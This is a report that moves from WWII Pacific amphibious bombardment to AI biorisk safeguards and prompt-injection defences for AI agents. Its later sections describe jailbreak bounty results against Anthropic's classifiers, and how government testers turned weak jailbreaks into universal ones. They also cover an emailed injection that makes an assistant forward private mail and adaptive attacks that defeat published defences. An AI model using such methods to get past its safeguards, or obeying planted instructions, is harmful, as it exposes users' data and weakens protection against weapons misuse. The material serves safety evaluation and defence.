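The next objectives were the joined islands of Roi and Namur, in the north of Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and Kwajalein Island, in the south. Land-based bombers began attacking Japanese air power in the Marshalls in mid-December. On 29 and 30 January, six fast battleships fired more than 2,000 sixteen-inch shells and nearly 10,000 five-inch shells at the objectives. The next day Rear Admiral Richard Conolly brought older battleships to within 2,000 yards, where gunners could aim directly at individual concrete positions. During the landings on 1 February, observers in aircraft reported the progress of the amphibious tractors, and the ships kept firing until just before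 the troops landed.

Roi-Namur fell in a day and a half and Kwajalein Island in three days. The 8,000 to 9,000 Japanese on the two objectives killed fewer than 300 Americans, or at most one for every 27 defenders. On Betio, the Americans had lost at least one man for every five or six defenders, even counting all 5,600 Japanese in the Gilbert Islands, some of whom were elsewhere.

The defences in the Marshalls were weaker than those at Tarawa. *The Marshalls* (Heinl and Crown, 1954), a Marine Corps study, reports that intelligence officers at first expected stronger fortifications, because Japan had held the islands for nearly thirty years. Air photographs gradually showed otherwise. Roi-Namur had four large blockhouses and almost twenty pillboxes, but virtually no organised defence behind its perimeter. The Americans again landed from the lagoon, where they expected fewer defences.

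The Americans had also changed almost everything else about the attack. A full division attacked each objective, whereas an understrength one had assaulted Betio at Tarawa. All the troop-carrying tractors had armour, and rocket-armed gunboats accompanied them. Most importantly, the Americans first captured small islands nearby and placed artillery on them.

The replica trials can account for only part of the improvement, and nobody can say how large a part. They may well have helped gunners choose shells and aiming points. But it was clear without them that three days of fire would do more than three hours, and that artillery on a neighbouring island would be useful. Julian Smith, the Marine commander at Tarawa, had wanted to place guns on neighbouring islands there, but the need for speed prevented it. One Marine officer recalled students proposing the same method in a school exercise in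 1936.

The rehearsals do not show how much difference training at Kahoolawe made either. The southern force rehearsed its gunfire at the Hawaiian range in January, while the northern force rehearsed off San Clemente, in California. Both forces did well, but some of the northern ships may have used Kahoolawe on other occasions.

### Saipan and Guam, summer 1944

In June 1944 the same senior commanders attacked Saipan, a much larger and more mountainous island, after only two days of bombardment. On the first day, fast battleships fired from long range with spotters who had little experience finding targets on such terrain. On the second day, the older battleships had to spend most of their time firing at coastal guns.

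Even this shelling drove the Japanese from the beaches. Major Yoshida, an intelligence officer in the garrison, said it had made their prepared positions untenable. But about 55 artillery pieces stood in a valley some two miles inland, with mortars closer to the shore, and the Americans had found none of them. Cloud had limited air photography. These weapons hit the amphibious tractors at the reef and went on shelling the beach, and the Americans did not eliminate them completely until the night of the second day after the landing.

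The landing on Guam was supposed to follow two days later, but the fighting on Saipan used up the reserve division, and the landing had to wait for another from Hawaii. The delay allowed thirteen days of bombardment, which Conolly directed. His staff kept a list of known targets, checked the damage on air photographs and added new targets as they appeared, keeping each one on the list until the ships had destroyed it.

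American casualties were about 7,300 on Guam and more than 16,000 on Saipan. The Naval Institute article attributes the difference to Guam's longer bombardment and assumes that the two garrisons were about the same size. Most later histories put considerably more Japanese troops on Saipan, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the method used on Guam had an advantage over Tarawa's because it measured damage to particular positions instead of shells fired.

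### Omaha Beach, June 1944

The bombing of Omaha Beach in Normandy, on 6 June 1944, failed at an earlier step because the bombs missed the defences. Weller notes that most German beach defences in Normandy were reinforced concrete, so the choice of bomb or shell would have mattered if it had hit them. The heavy bombers had to drop through cloud, and their crews delayed the release to avoid hitting the approaching boats. The bombs fell inland, some as much as three miles away. They left the beach defences almost untouched, and the infantry did not find the craters in which they had expected to shelter.

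A trial against a replica bunker would have shown what a bomb does when it hits, but not whether crews could hit a narrow strip of coast in bad weather with their own troops just offshore. The plan depended on both, and the rule that protected those troops made a hit much less likely.

### Iwo Jima, February 1945

Major General Harry Schmidt, whose Marines were to take Iwo Jima, asked for ten days of naval bombardment. The navy offered three and later refused his reduced request for four. Naval commanders argued that ships would have trouble replacing their ammunition so far from base and that a long bombardment would lose the element of surprise. They also wanted the bombardment to coincide with a carrier raid on the Tokyo area, meant to keep Japanese aircraft away from the landing.

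After two of the three days of bombardment, photo interpreters could confirm the destruction of only 3 of the 20 blockhouses near the landing beaches and a small share of about 100 pillboxes. Low cloud had hindered the first day's firing. On the second day, twelve gunboats approached the shore to cover swimmers surveying the beaches. Japanese gunners, apparently believing that the landing had begun, opened fire and hit most of the gunboats. The fire revealed thirteen guns in concrete casemates on a bluff overlooking the beaches, where American intelligence had listed "four possible anti-tank guns".

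That night Rear Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the bombardment, decided to devote the last day to the beach defences and the guns that covered them, and to leave artillery, mortars and inland blockhouses for later. At first light the heavy ships moved in to point-blank range.

The battleship *Nevada* fired on blockhouses with reinforced concrete walls five feet thick, behind at least twenty feet of sand. From the ship, each one looked like a slight mound, and the gunners could identify it only because an interpreter had marked it with an arrow on a photograph. They fired single aimed shots, first to blow away the sand and then to break the concrete. An average blockhouse took nine rounds and about fifteen minutes, so one battleship could have destroyed all twenty in five hours. By 1945, a known blockhouse was no longer very hard to destroy, and the difficulty was in finding blockhouses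 and getting close enough to them.

| Target near the landing beaches | Destroyed after two days | Destroyed after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Blockhouses (20) | 3 | 16 |
| Pillboxes (about 100) | A small share | About half |

The ships also put seventeen coastal defence guns out of action on the third day. None of the thirteen guns on the bluff fired during the landing.

These counts measured progress against the kind of defence the Americans had met at Tarawa, where the Japanese had orders to destroy the attackers at the water's edge. Lieutenant General Tadamichi Kuribayashi, the commander on Iwo Jima, thought this hopeless because he believed American naval gunfire could get troops ashore on any beach. He placed his main defences inland, connected many of them by tunnels, and forbade the mass charges that had wasted men on other islands. He ordered his gunners to hold their fire until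 troops and equipment crowded the beach. Japanese naval officers had insisted on many of the beach pillboxes against his wishes, so some of the destroyed positions the Americans counted were ones he had not thought worth building.

The Marines met fairly light resistance at first, but about an hour after the landing, heavy fire began to fall on the beaches. The rear areas held more than 130 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers, too many and too well dug in for the ships to silence quickly. The Americans needed days to eliminate them. Nearly 7,000 Americans died in the battle for the island.

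The Naval Institute article cites lighter casualties on the first day than over the following seven days as evidence that the bombardment worked. This evidence is weak because Kuribayashi's plan would have produced the same pattern. When defenders fight at the water's edge, the attacker learns within minutes how well the bombardment worked. Because Kuribayashi's men waited, the Marines were already ashore when they found out.

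### Steady learning or strategic haste

The usual account, that the Americans made terrible mistakes at Tarawa, studied them and improved with each landing, is largely true of their technique. According to the Naval Institute article, exercises at Kahoolawe included the lessons of Saipan and Guam within weeks of each campaign's end. Officers who would direct fire from the shore rode on ships at the range to learn what the guns could do. A squadron of fighter pilots specially trained to spot targets joined the fleet before Iwo Jima. *Nevada*'s fire, at nine rounds per blockhouse, was far more precise than the area fire of November 1943.

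The historian Donald K. Mitchener, in *U.S. Naval Gunfire Support in the Pacific War* (2021), argues that strategic haste often overrode what the navy and Marines had learned. The lengths of the bombardments support him. The Marshalls received three days, Saipan two, Guam thirteen and Iwo Jima three, and Guam's was long only because of an unplanned delay. If learning had determined the lengths, they should have increased as the islands became larger and better defended. Even the Naval Institute article, which is enthusiastic about the progress of naval gunnery, says of the Marshalls that "It would never be done so well again."

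The navy had learned at Saipan to fire at likely artillery and mortar positions even when it had no proof that weapons were there. At Iwo Jima, on the last day before the landing, Blandy had to leave such targets alone because the beach defences were still standing and he had run out of time. Ships did fire into the rear areas on the day of the landing.

There was reason to hurry, though, because ships waiting off an island for a longer bombardment would have been exposed to attack. In the Gilberts, the army took longer than expected to capture Butaritari, the other main objective, and the carriers had to stay nearby. A Japanese submarine sank one of them, *Liscome Bay*, and more than 600 men died.

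The ten days of bombardment Schmidt wanted might not have solved the problem at Iwo Jima either. The rate of destruction on the third day suggests that more time would have saved lives by removing most of the remaining blockhouses and pillboxes. But American bombers had been attacking the island for more than two months, and the Japanese had kept digging throughout. Extra days would have helped less against hidden positions, where Kuribayashi had put most of his strength.

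## Safeguards against biological weapons misuse, 2025–2026

AI companies have not yet been able to learn from a real attack how well their safeguards against biological weapons misuse work. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, and successful biological attacks of any kind are exceedingly rare. Another year without an attack is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because most years would pass without one even if they didn't.

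### The person in the threat model

Developers worry most about someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the training to make a weapon. People with the motive rarely have the biological expertise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that a capable model could give that expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". In this scenario, the person asks a model for help at each step, from planning to working out why an experiment failed.

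*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the first paper on the filters Anthropic built against biological weapons misuse. According to the paper, a novice attempting such misuse would need reliable answers from the model, because a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The model would also have to help with the vast majority of steps, in much more detail than a general overview of the subject.

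OpenAI's and Anthropic's danger thresholds concern much the same kind of user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify models that "significantly help" individuals deploy such weapons. Both thresholds are about uplift, but the companies use such different tasks and scoring methods that outsiders cannot compare their results.

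A direct test would require somebody to try to make a weapon, which would be dangerous and illegal, so researchers use safe tasks that call for similar skills. Nobody can check how well success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one, because that would require doing the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how well one safe task predicts another similar one before drawing conclusions about weapons. Their example of an adequate result is a prediction that explains a quarter of the variation in performance. That is a low bar, and meeting it would still leave any prediction from safe tasks to dangerous ones a guess.

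### Question sets and graded plans

Question sets are the cheapest way to evaluate a model's capabilities. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that virologists answered 22.1 percent correctly in their own areas of expertise, while the leading model at the time answered 43.8 percent correctly. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

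Companies used to cite models' scores on question-answering tests as reassurance, arguing that a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to turn a novice into one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument failed once models overtook the experts on most of these tests. A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's questions, but not that it can turn a novice into an expert, because a novice may not know what to ask.

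In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On the virology questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, which was better than the virologists but far below the 43.8 percent that a model of the same generation had scored alone. The novices therefore did not get much of the information that the models could have given them.

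In another kind of test, participants write a plan for a biological attack or for making a virus, and experts grade it. The usual result is an uplift ratio, the average score of participants who had access to the AI model divided by the average score of those who did not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios for two of Anthropic's 2025 models, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

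A later model can have a lower ratio without being less helpful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. If full marks are 1, people who already score 0.37 cannot improve more than 2.7-fold. If participants would score nothing on their own, any score with a model makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as the most serious warning. A ratio therefore means little without the baseline score. In the Mythos trial, the markers judged none of the plans fully viable.

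The comparison group can also change what a trial measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, some with the company's new model, Beam, and others with Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. Markers checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and the Beam group did worse. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what Kimi K3 already offers. The trial did not measure how much either model adds to an internet search, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

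### The laboratory trial of 2025

Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether good answers turn into practical skill. The few such trials before 2025 had at most ten participants each. Anthropic's trial had eight and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

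The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do rather than how well the safeguards worked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that used safe materials and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use as a tool. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The people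 judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a result almost nobody had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
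| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The comparison is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in all. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

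They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent chance that the effect is positive. Other results also favored the group with AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, however, because each step depended on the one before, so an early lead would carry through to later steps.

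The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, and the upper end of the pooled estimate is about half that. One of the trial's authors reports in METR's account that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

The trial does not show that the models were safe. For the full core sequence, it failed to find a difference but lacked the statistical power to show that any difference was small. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps as separate tasks, so the trial left out much of what a real attempt would involve. It covered only novices, and a model might give more help to a team with some training, who could spot its mistakes and ask better questions. Nobody seems to have tested that in a laboratory.

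Even a clear finding of uplift would not directly show how much the risk of attack had increased. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Why the models did not help more

How long the result stays relevant depends on why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill acquired by practice and by watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge was the obstacle, a model that writes better answers would not remove it.

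The other explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found frequent incorrect advice. They also show a 2026 model choosing correctly where a mid-2025 model had chosen wrongly. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result is already going out of date.

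The pattern across tasks fits the second explanation somewhat better. More than half of the participants without AI managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. It was also the task where models helped most clearly. Far fewer people assembled the DNA, a task on which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Still, better advice in a transcript is another proxy. The novices of 2025 also had trouble using advice, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

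A new trial could settle this, but nobody appears to have published a completed one with 2026 models. Reflection reported in November 2026 that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what scores on the quicker tests mean. Between trials, companies would release models based on the quicker tests, then tighten the safeguards if a trial gave worrying results. Companies cannot tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model after release, because users already have their own copies.

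### How Anthropic's classifiers work

The trials cannot rule out uplift, so it matters a great deal whether the safeguards would stop the person in the threat model. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such a safeguard, a set of classifiers that scan conversations with its Claude models and block those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The first version used an input classifier to check the user's message before Claude answered and an output classifier to check the answer as Claude wrote it. The output classifier updated its estimate of harm after every token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), and the answer stopped if the estimate passed a set level.

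Anthropic could not train these classifiers on real attempts to make weapons, so it had a model generate examples. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of each kind. Other programs translated and reworded them, or put them into the form of known jailbreaks. The allowed examples matter as much as the blocked ones, since a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry may block all chemistry.

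An output classifier must judge answers before they are finished, and a harmful answer can start with the same sentence as a harmless one. Ordinary training would teach the classifier to give that sentence a 50 percent chance of harm, although there is nothing wrong with it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the later versions, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by weighting each position in the text in proportion to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the classifier's harm score at that position and *τ* sets how strongly high scores dominate. Training then concentrates on the positions where the classifier is most confident of harm, and the harmless opening hardly counts. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word does not end a conversation.

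### Synthetic prompts, paid attackers and a public challenge

Anthropic first invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype through a bounty programme, and 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a range from 3,200 to 7,400. Each attacker had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. Nobody found one. In nine of the 113 reports, the attacker got answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No attacker's report had more than five answers at full detail.

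The highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited the grading scheme. Their answers earned points but were much less useful than an unguarded model's, so the scores may overstate how much useful information leaked. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier, which let some text through after the classifier had triggered. A real attacker could also exploit such an error.

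The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable in a commercial product. Its record therefore showed little about how well a usable version would resist attacks. Anthropic then built a cheaper version, this time for chemical weapons, that increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. The company tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers.

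The 86 percent figure, like any attack success rate, depends on the attacks chosen. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of messages from the bounty programme, Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14 percent of them, because the attackers had often softened their questions to get past the filter. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5 percent. The classifiers greatly reduced harmful answers in both tests.

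For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one.

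The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the emphasis on universal jailbreaks because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues counter that a novice needs help with nearly every step. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps that all needed detailed answers, the chance of getting every one would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot try again or find a missing answer elsewhere. Someone who already knows most of the process may need only one answer. Anthropic's later tests partly address Willison's criticism by also counting jailbreaks that work on more than five of eight questions.

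### What attackers found and Anthropic rebuilt

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, got further than the public had. Their testers had more access, including to versions of Claude without safeguards, a description of how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found several universal jailbreaks, some before the classifiers went into use and some after. They also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one through repeated small improvements. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually, but one led it to restructure the whole system. Anthropic published no hours or success rates for this work, so it is hard to compare with the bounty programme.

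The underlying weakness was that the output classifier read each answer without the question, so attackers could make an answer look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more computation. They then added a small classifier that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally while writing. Because Claude produces those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

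Paid attackers tried to jailbreak all four designs. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks reported | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
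| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and well documented, but the evidence that the final design is more resistant to jailbreaks is weaker than it appears. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. At the first design's rate of 0.0187 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average. If the final design were no better than the first, attackers would still have about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Attack queries are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The bounty's questions and payments also changed between the earlier and later tests.

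The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. A company that had relied on the programme alone would have concluded that the design had none.

The refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology or chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 version's increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The rate for working scientists, who lose the most from false alarms, can therefore be much higher than the 0.05 percent average.

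### How far a paid attacker resembles a would-be terrorist

The paid attackers had several advantages over the person in the threat model. Anthropic chose them partly for their experience with jailbreaks and told them how the system worked. They also found out whether the answers they obtained were good. In the public challenge, an automatic grader assessed the answers, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

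That difference matters because jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, it got 74.2 percent right. It got 49 percent and 32.3 percent when they put the questions in the form of two successful jailbreaks. A novice could not tell which answers had become wrong. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

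The attackers in these tests are a weaker stand-in for real ones on persistence. Active attackers in the first bounty programme spent about 26 hours each, and those in the public challenge about 11. Someone planning mass murder might keep trying for months. The paid attackers could also stop once they had half the detail a model without safeguards would give, which was enough to earn payment. Anthropic argues that in real use it would notice people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and could update the system. The challenge did not test this defence, because neither happened while it ran.

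The person in the threat model also doesn't have to be good at jailbreaking, because a novice can copy a method that an expert has found and posted. What matters is the skill of the best attacker willing to share, and the bounty programme measures how long such people take to find a method. Anthropic evidently takes this route seriously, since it pays outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. It also exempts some vetted users from the classifiers, so someone who got hold of one of their accounts would not need a jailbreak.

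Testing with set questions is another simplification. In the first bounty programme, participants got the model to answer the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so the result depended a lot on which ten questions Anthropic had chosen. A real novice would first have to work out what to ask, but a model can help with that too. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation.

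### From results to decisions

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Under this rule, an ambiguous result like that of the laboratory trial is a reason to keep the safeguards.

The 2026 system cards contain more ambiguous results like these. In the Mythos Preview trial, for example, the model improved plans, but they still fell short. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes a more reassuring result from a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, on which the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 percent and human experts scored 54 percent. But models have outscored experts on most of the other tests, so this one result cannot restore the old argument for safety.

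The rule sets a cautious standard for capability, but it needs an equally clear one for the safeguard. Being unable to rule out uplift justifies adding a classifier, but it does not establish how many hours a jailbreak should take to find before the classifier is good enough. Linking those hours to expected harm requires a separate argument. METR also argues for building safeguards early because they take months to develop and would come too late if a company waited for a trial to show they were needed.

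Outside experts doubt the current safeguards are enough. Several biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that widely available models had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. One compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. They also acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening the safeguards.

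Neither side's evidence measures uplift, which is how much a chatbot adds to what a person could do without it. An alarming transcript has no comparison group, and even if the facts are public, a novice may be unable to find them, put them in order or notice what is missing. After Relman's test, the company added safeguards to its chatbot that he considered insufficient.

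## Defences of AI agents against prompt injection

A chatbot's own user carries out a jailbreak, but is usually the victim of a prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them against the user's interest. The danger grew when companies turned chatbots into agents, which use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line and act on what they find there.

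Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who regularly asks an assistant to summarise unread mail. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing instructions, and the assistant forwards the user's private mail to the attacker. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved email together, and current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request.

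The attacker cannot see the user's conversation and does not know what private data it contains, so the planted text has to work in many different conversations. But once he has a text that does, he can send it to thousands of people. Shi and colleagues developed highly successful texts of this kind against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

### Training, filters and limits

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. A cheaper method is to add a warning to the prompt, or to mark which text is trusted and which is not. They can also add a filter, similar to the classifiers that companies use against biological misuse. All of these defences work only if a model can tell an attack from ordinary text.

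The alternative is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads. A developer can make the agent commit to a plan before it opens any outside material, or require the user to approve each action. The developer or the user can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains nothing worth stealing.

### Twelve defences tested again

Most developers of these defences tested them on a fixed list of existing attacks, often developed against other models, rather than against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above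 90 percent against most of the twelve.

Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers reported that 2 percent of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Data Sentinel is a detector whose developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every case.

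For the AgentDojo tests, which simulate office and travel tasks, the team used a program that writes an attack, receives feedback on how the defended system responded, and revises it, up to 800 times. The results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, allow a direct comparison:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
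| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |

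The defences MELON and PIGuard stopped every attack on a fixed list but failed against most adaptive attacks. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, none of the listed attacks worked even without a defence, so the list could not be used to test whether adding one helped. Adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent of cases without a defence, and in 47 to 81 percent with one of the defences added.

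Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten rather than how much work that took, so they gave their search program plenty of computing power and access to the filters' confidence scores. In practice, an attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn why the attack failed. The team accepts that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The search program was also a weaker attacker than people could be. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 percent of them. But the program had only one run at each combination, while hundreds of people may have tried it. Of the three participants who tried all 29, only one did better than the program, succeeding on 75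 percent.

### Gemini 2.5 against old and new attacks

Shi and colleagues had already seen the same gap in Google's model. To make Gemini 2.5 more resistant, they trained it on injections that had worked against Gemini 2.0. They then gave both models 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the older one. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5.

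Attacks succeeded much more often when Shi and colleagues let three automated attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The strongest method stole a passport number through the email tool in 53.6 percent of trials and through the calendar tool in 94.6 percent. They write that without these tests they would have "incorrectly concluded" that the model was more robust than it is.

The training reduced the average attack success rate across the three methods and both tools from 89 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 42 percent on Gemini 2.5, and one method dropped from 98.6 percent to zero on the calendar task. But an attacker will use whichever method works, so the 94.6 percent matters more than the average.

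Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut that 94.6 percent to 6.2 percent. Shi and colleagues suspect the warning suits their test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the agent, and may do less against longer attacks. It could also hinder users who want the assistant to pass on private details. They tested the model without the other protections in Google's products, so these figures don't show the rate for Gemini's users.

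### Public competitions

A larger group of attackers took part in a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Only about 3 percent of the attempts (more than 62,000) succeeded, but participants got every model to break every type of rule they targeted. A low success rate therefore does not stop an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

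The totals combine prompt injections with attacks that users type directly into the chat. The prompt injections worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for the direct attacks.

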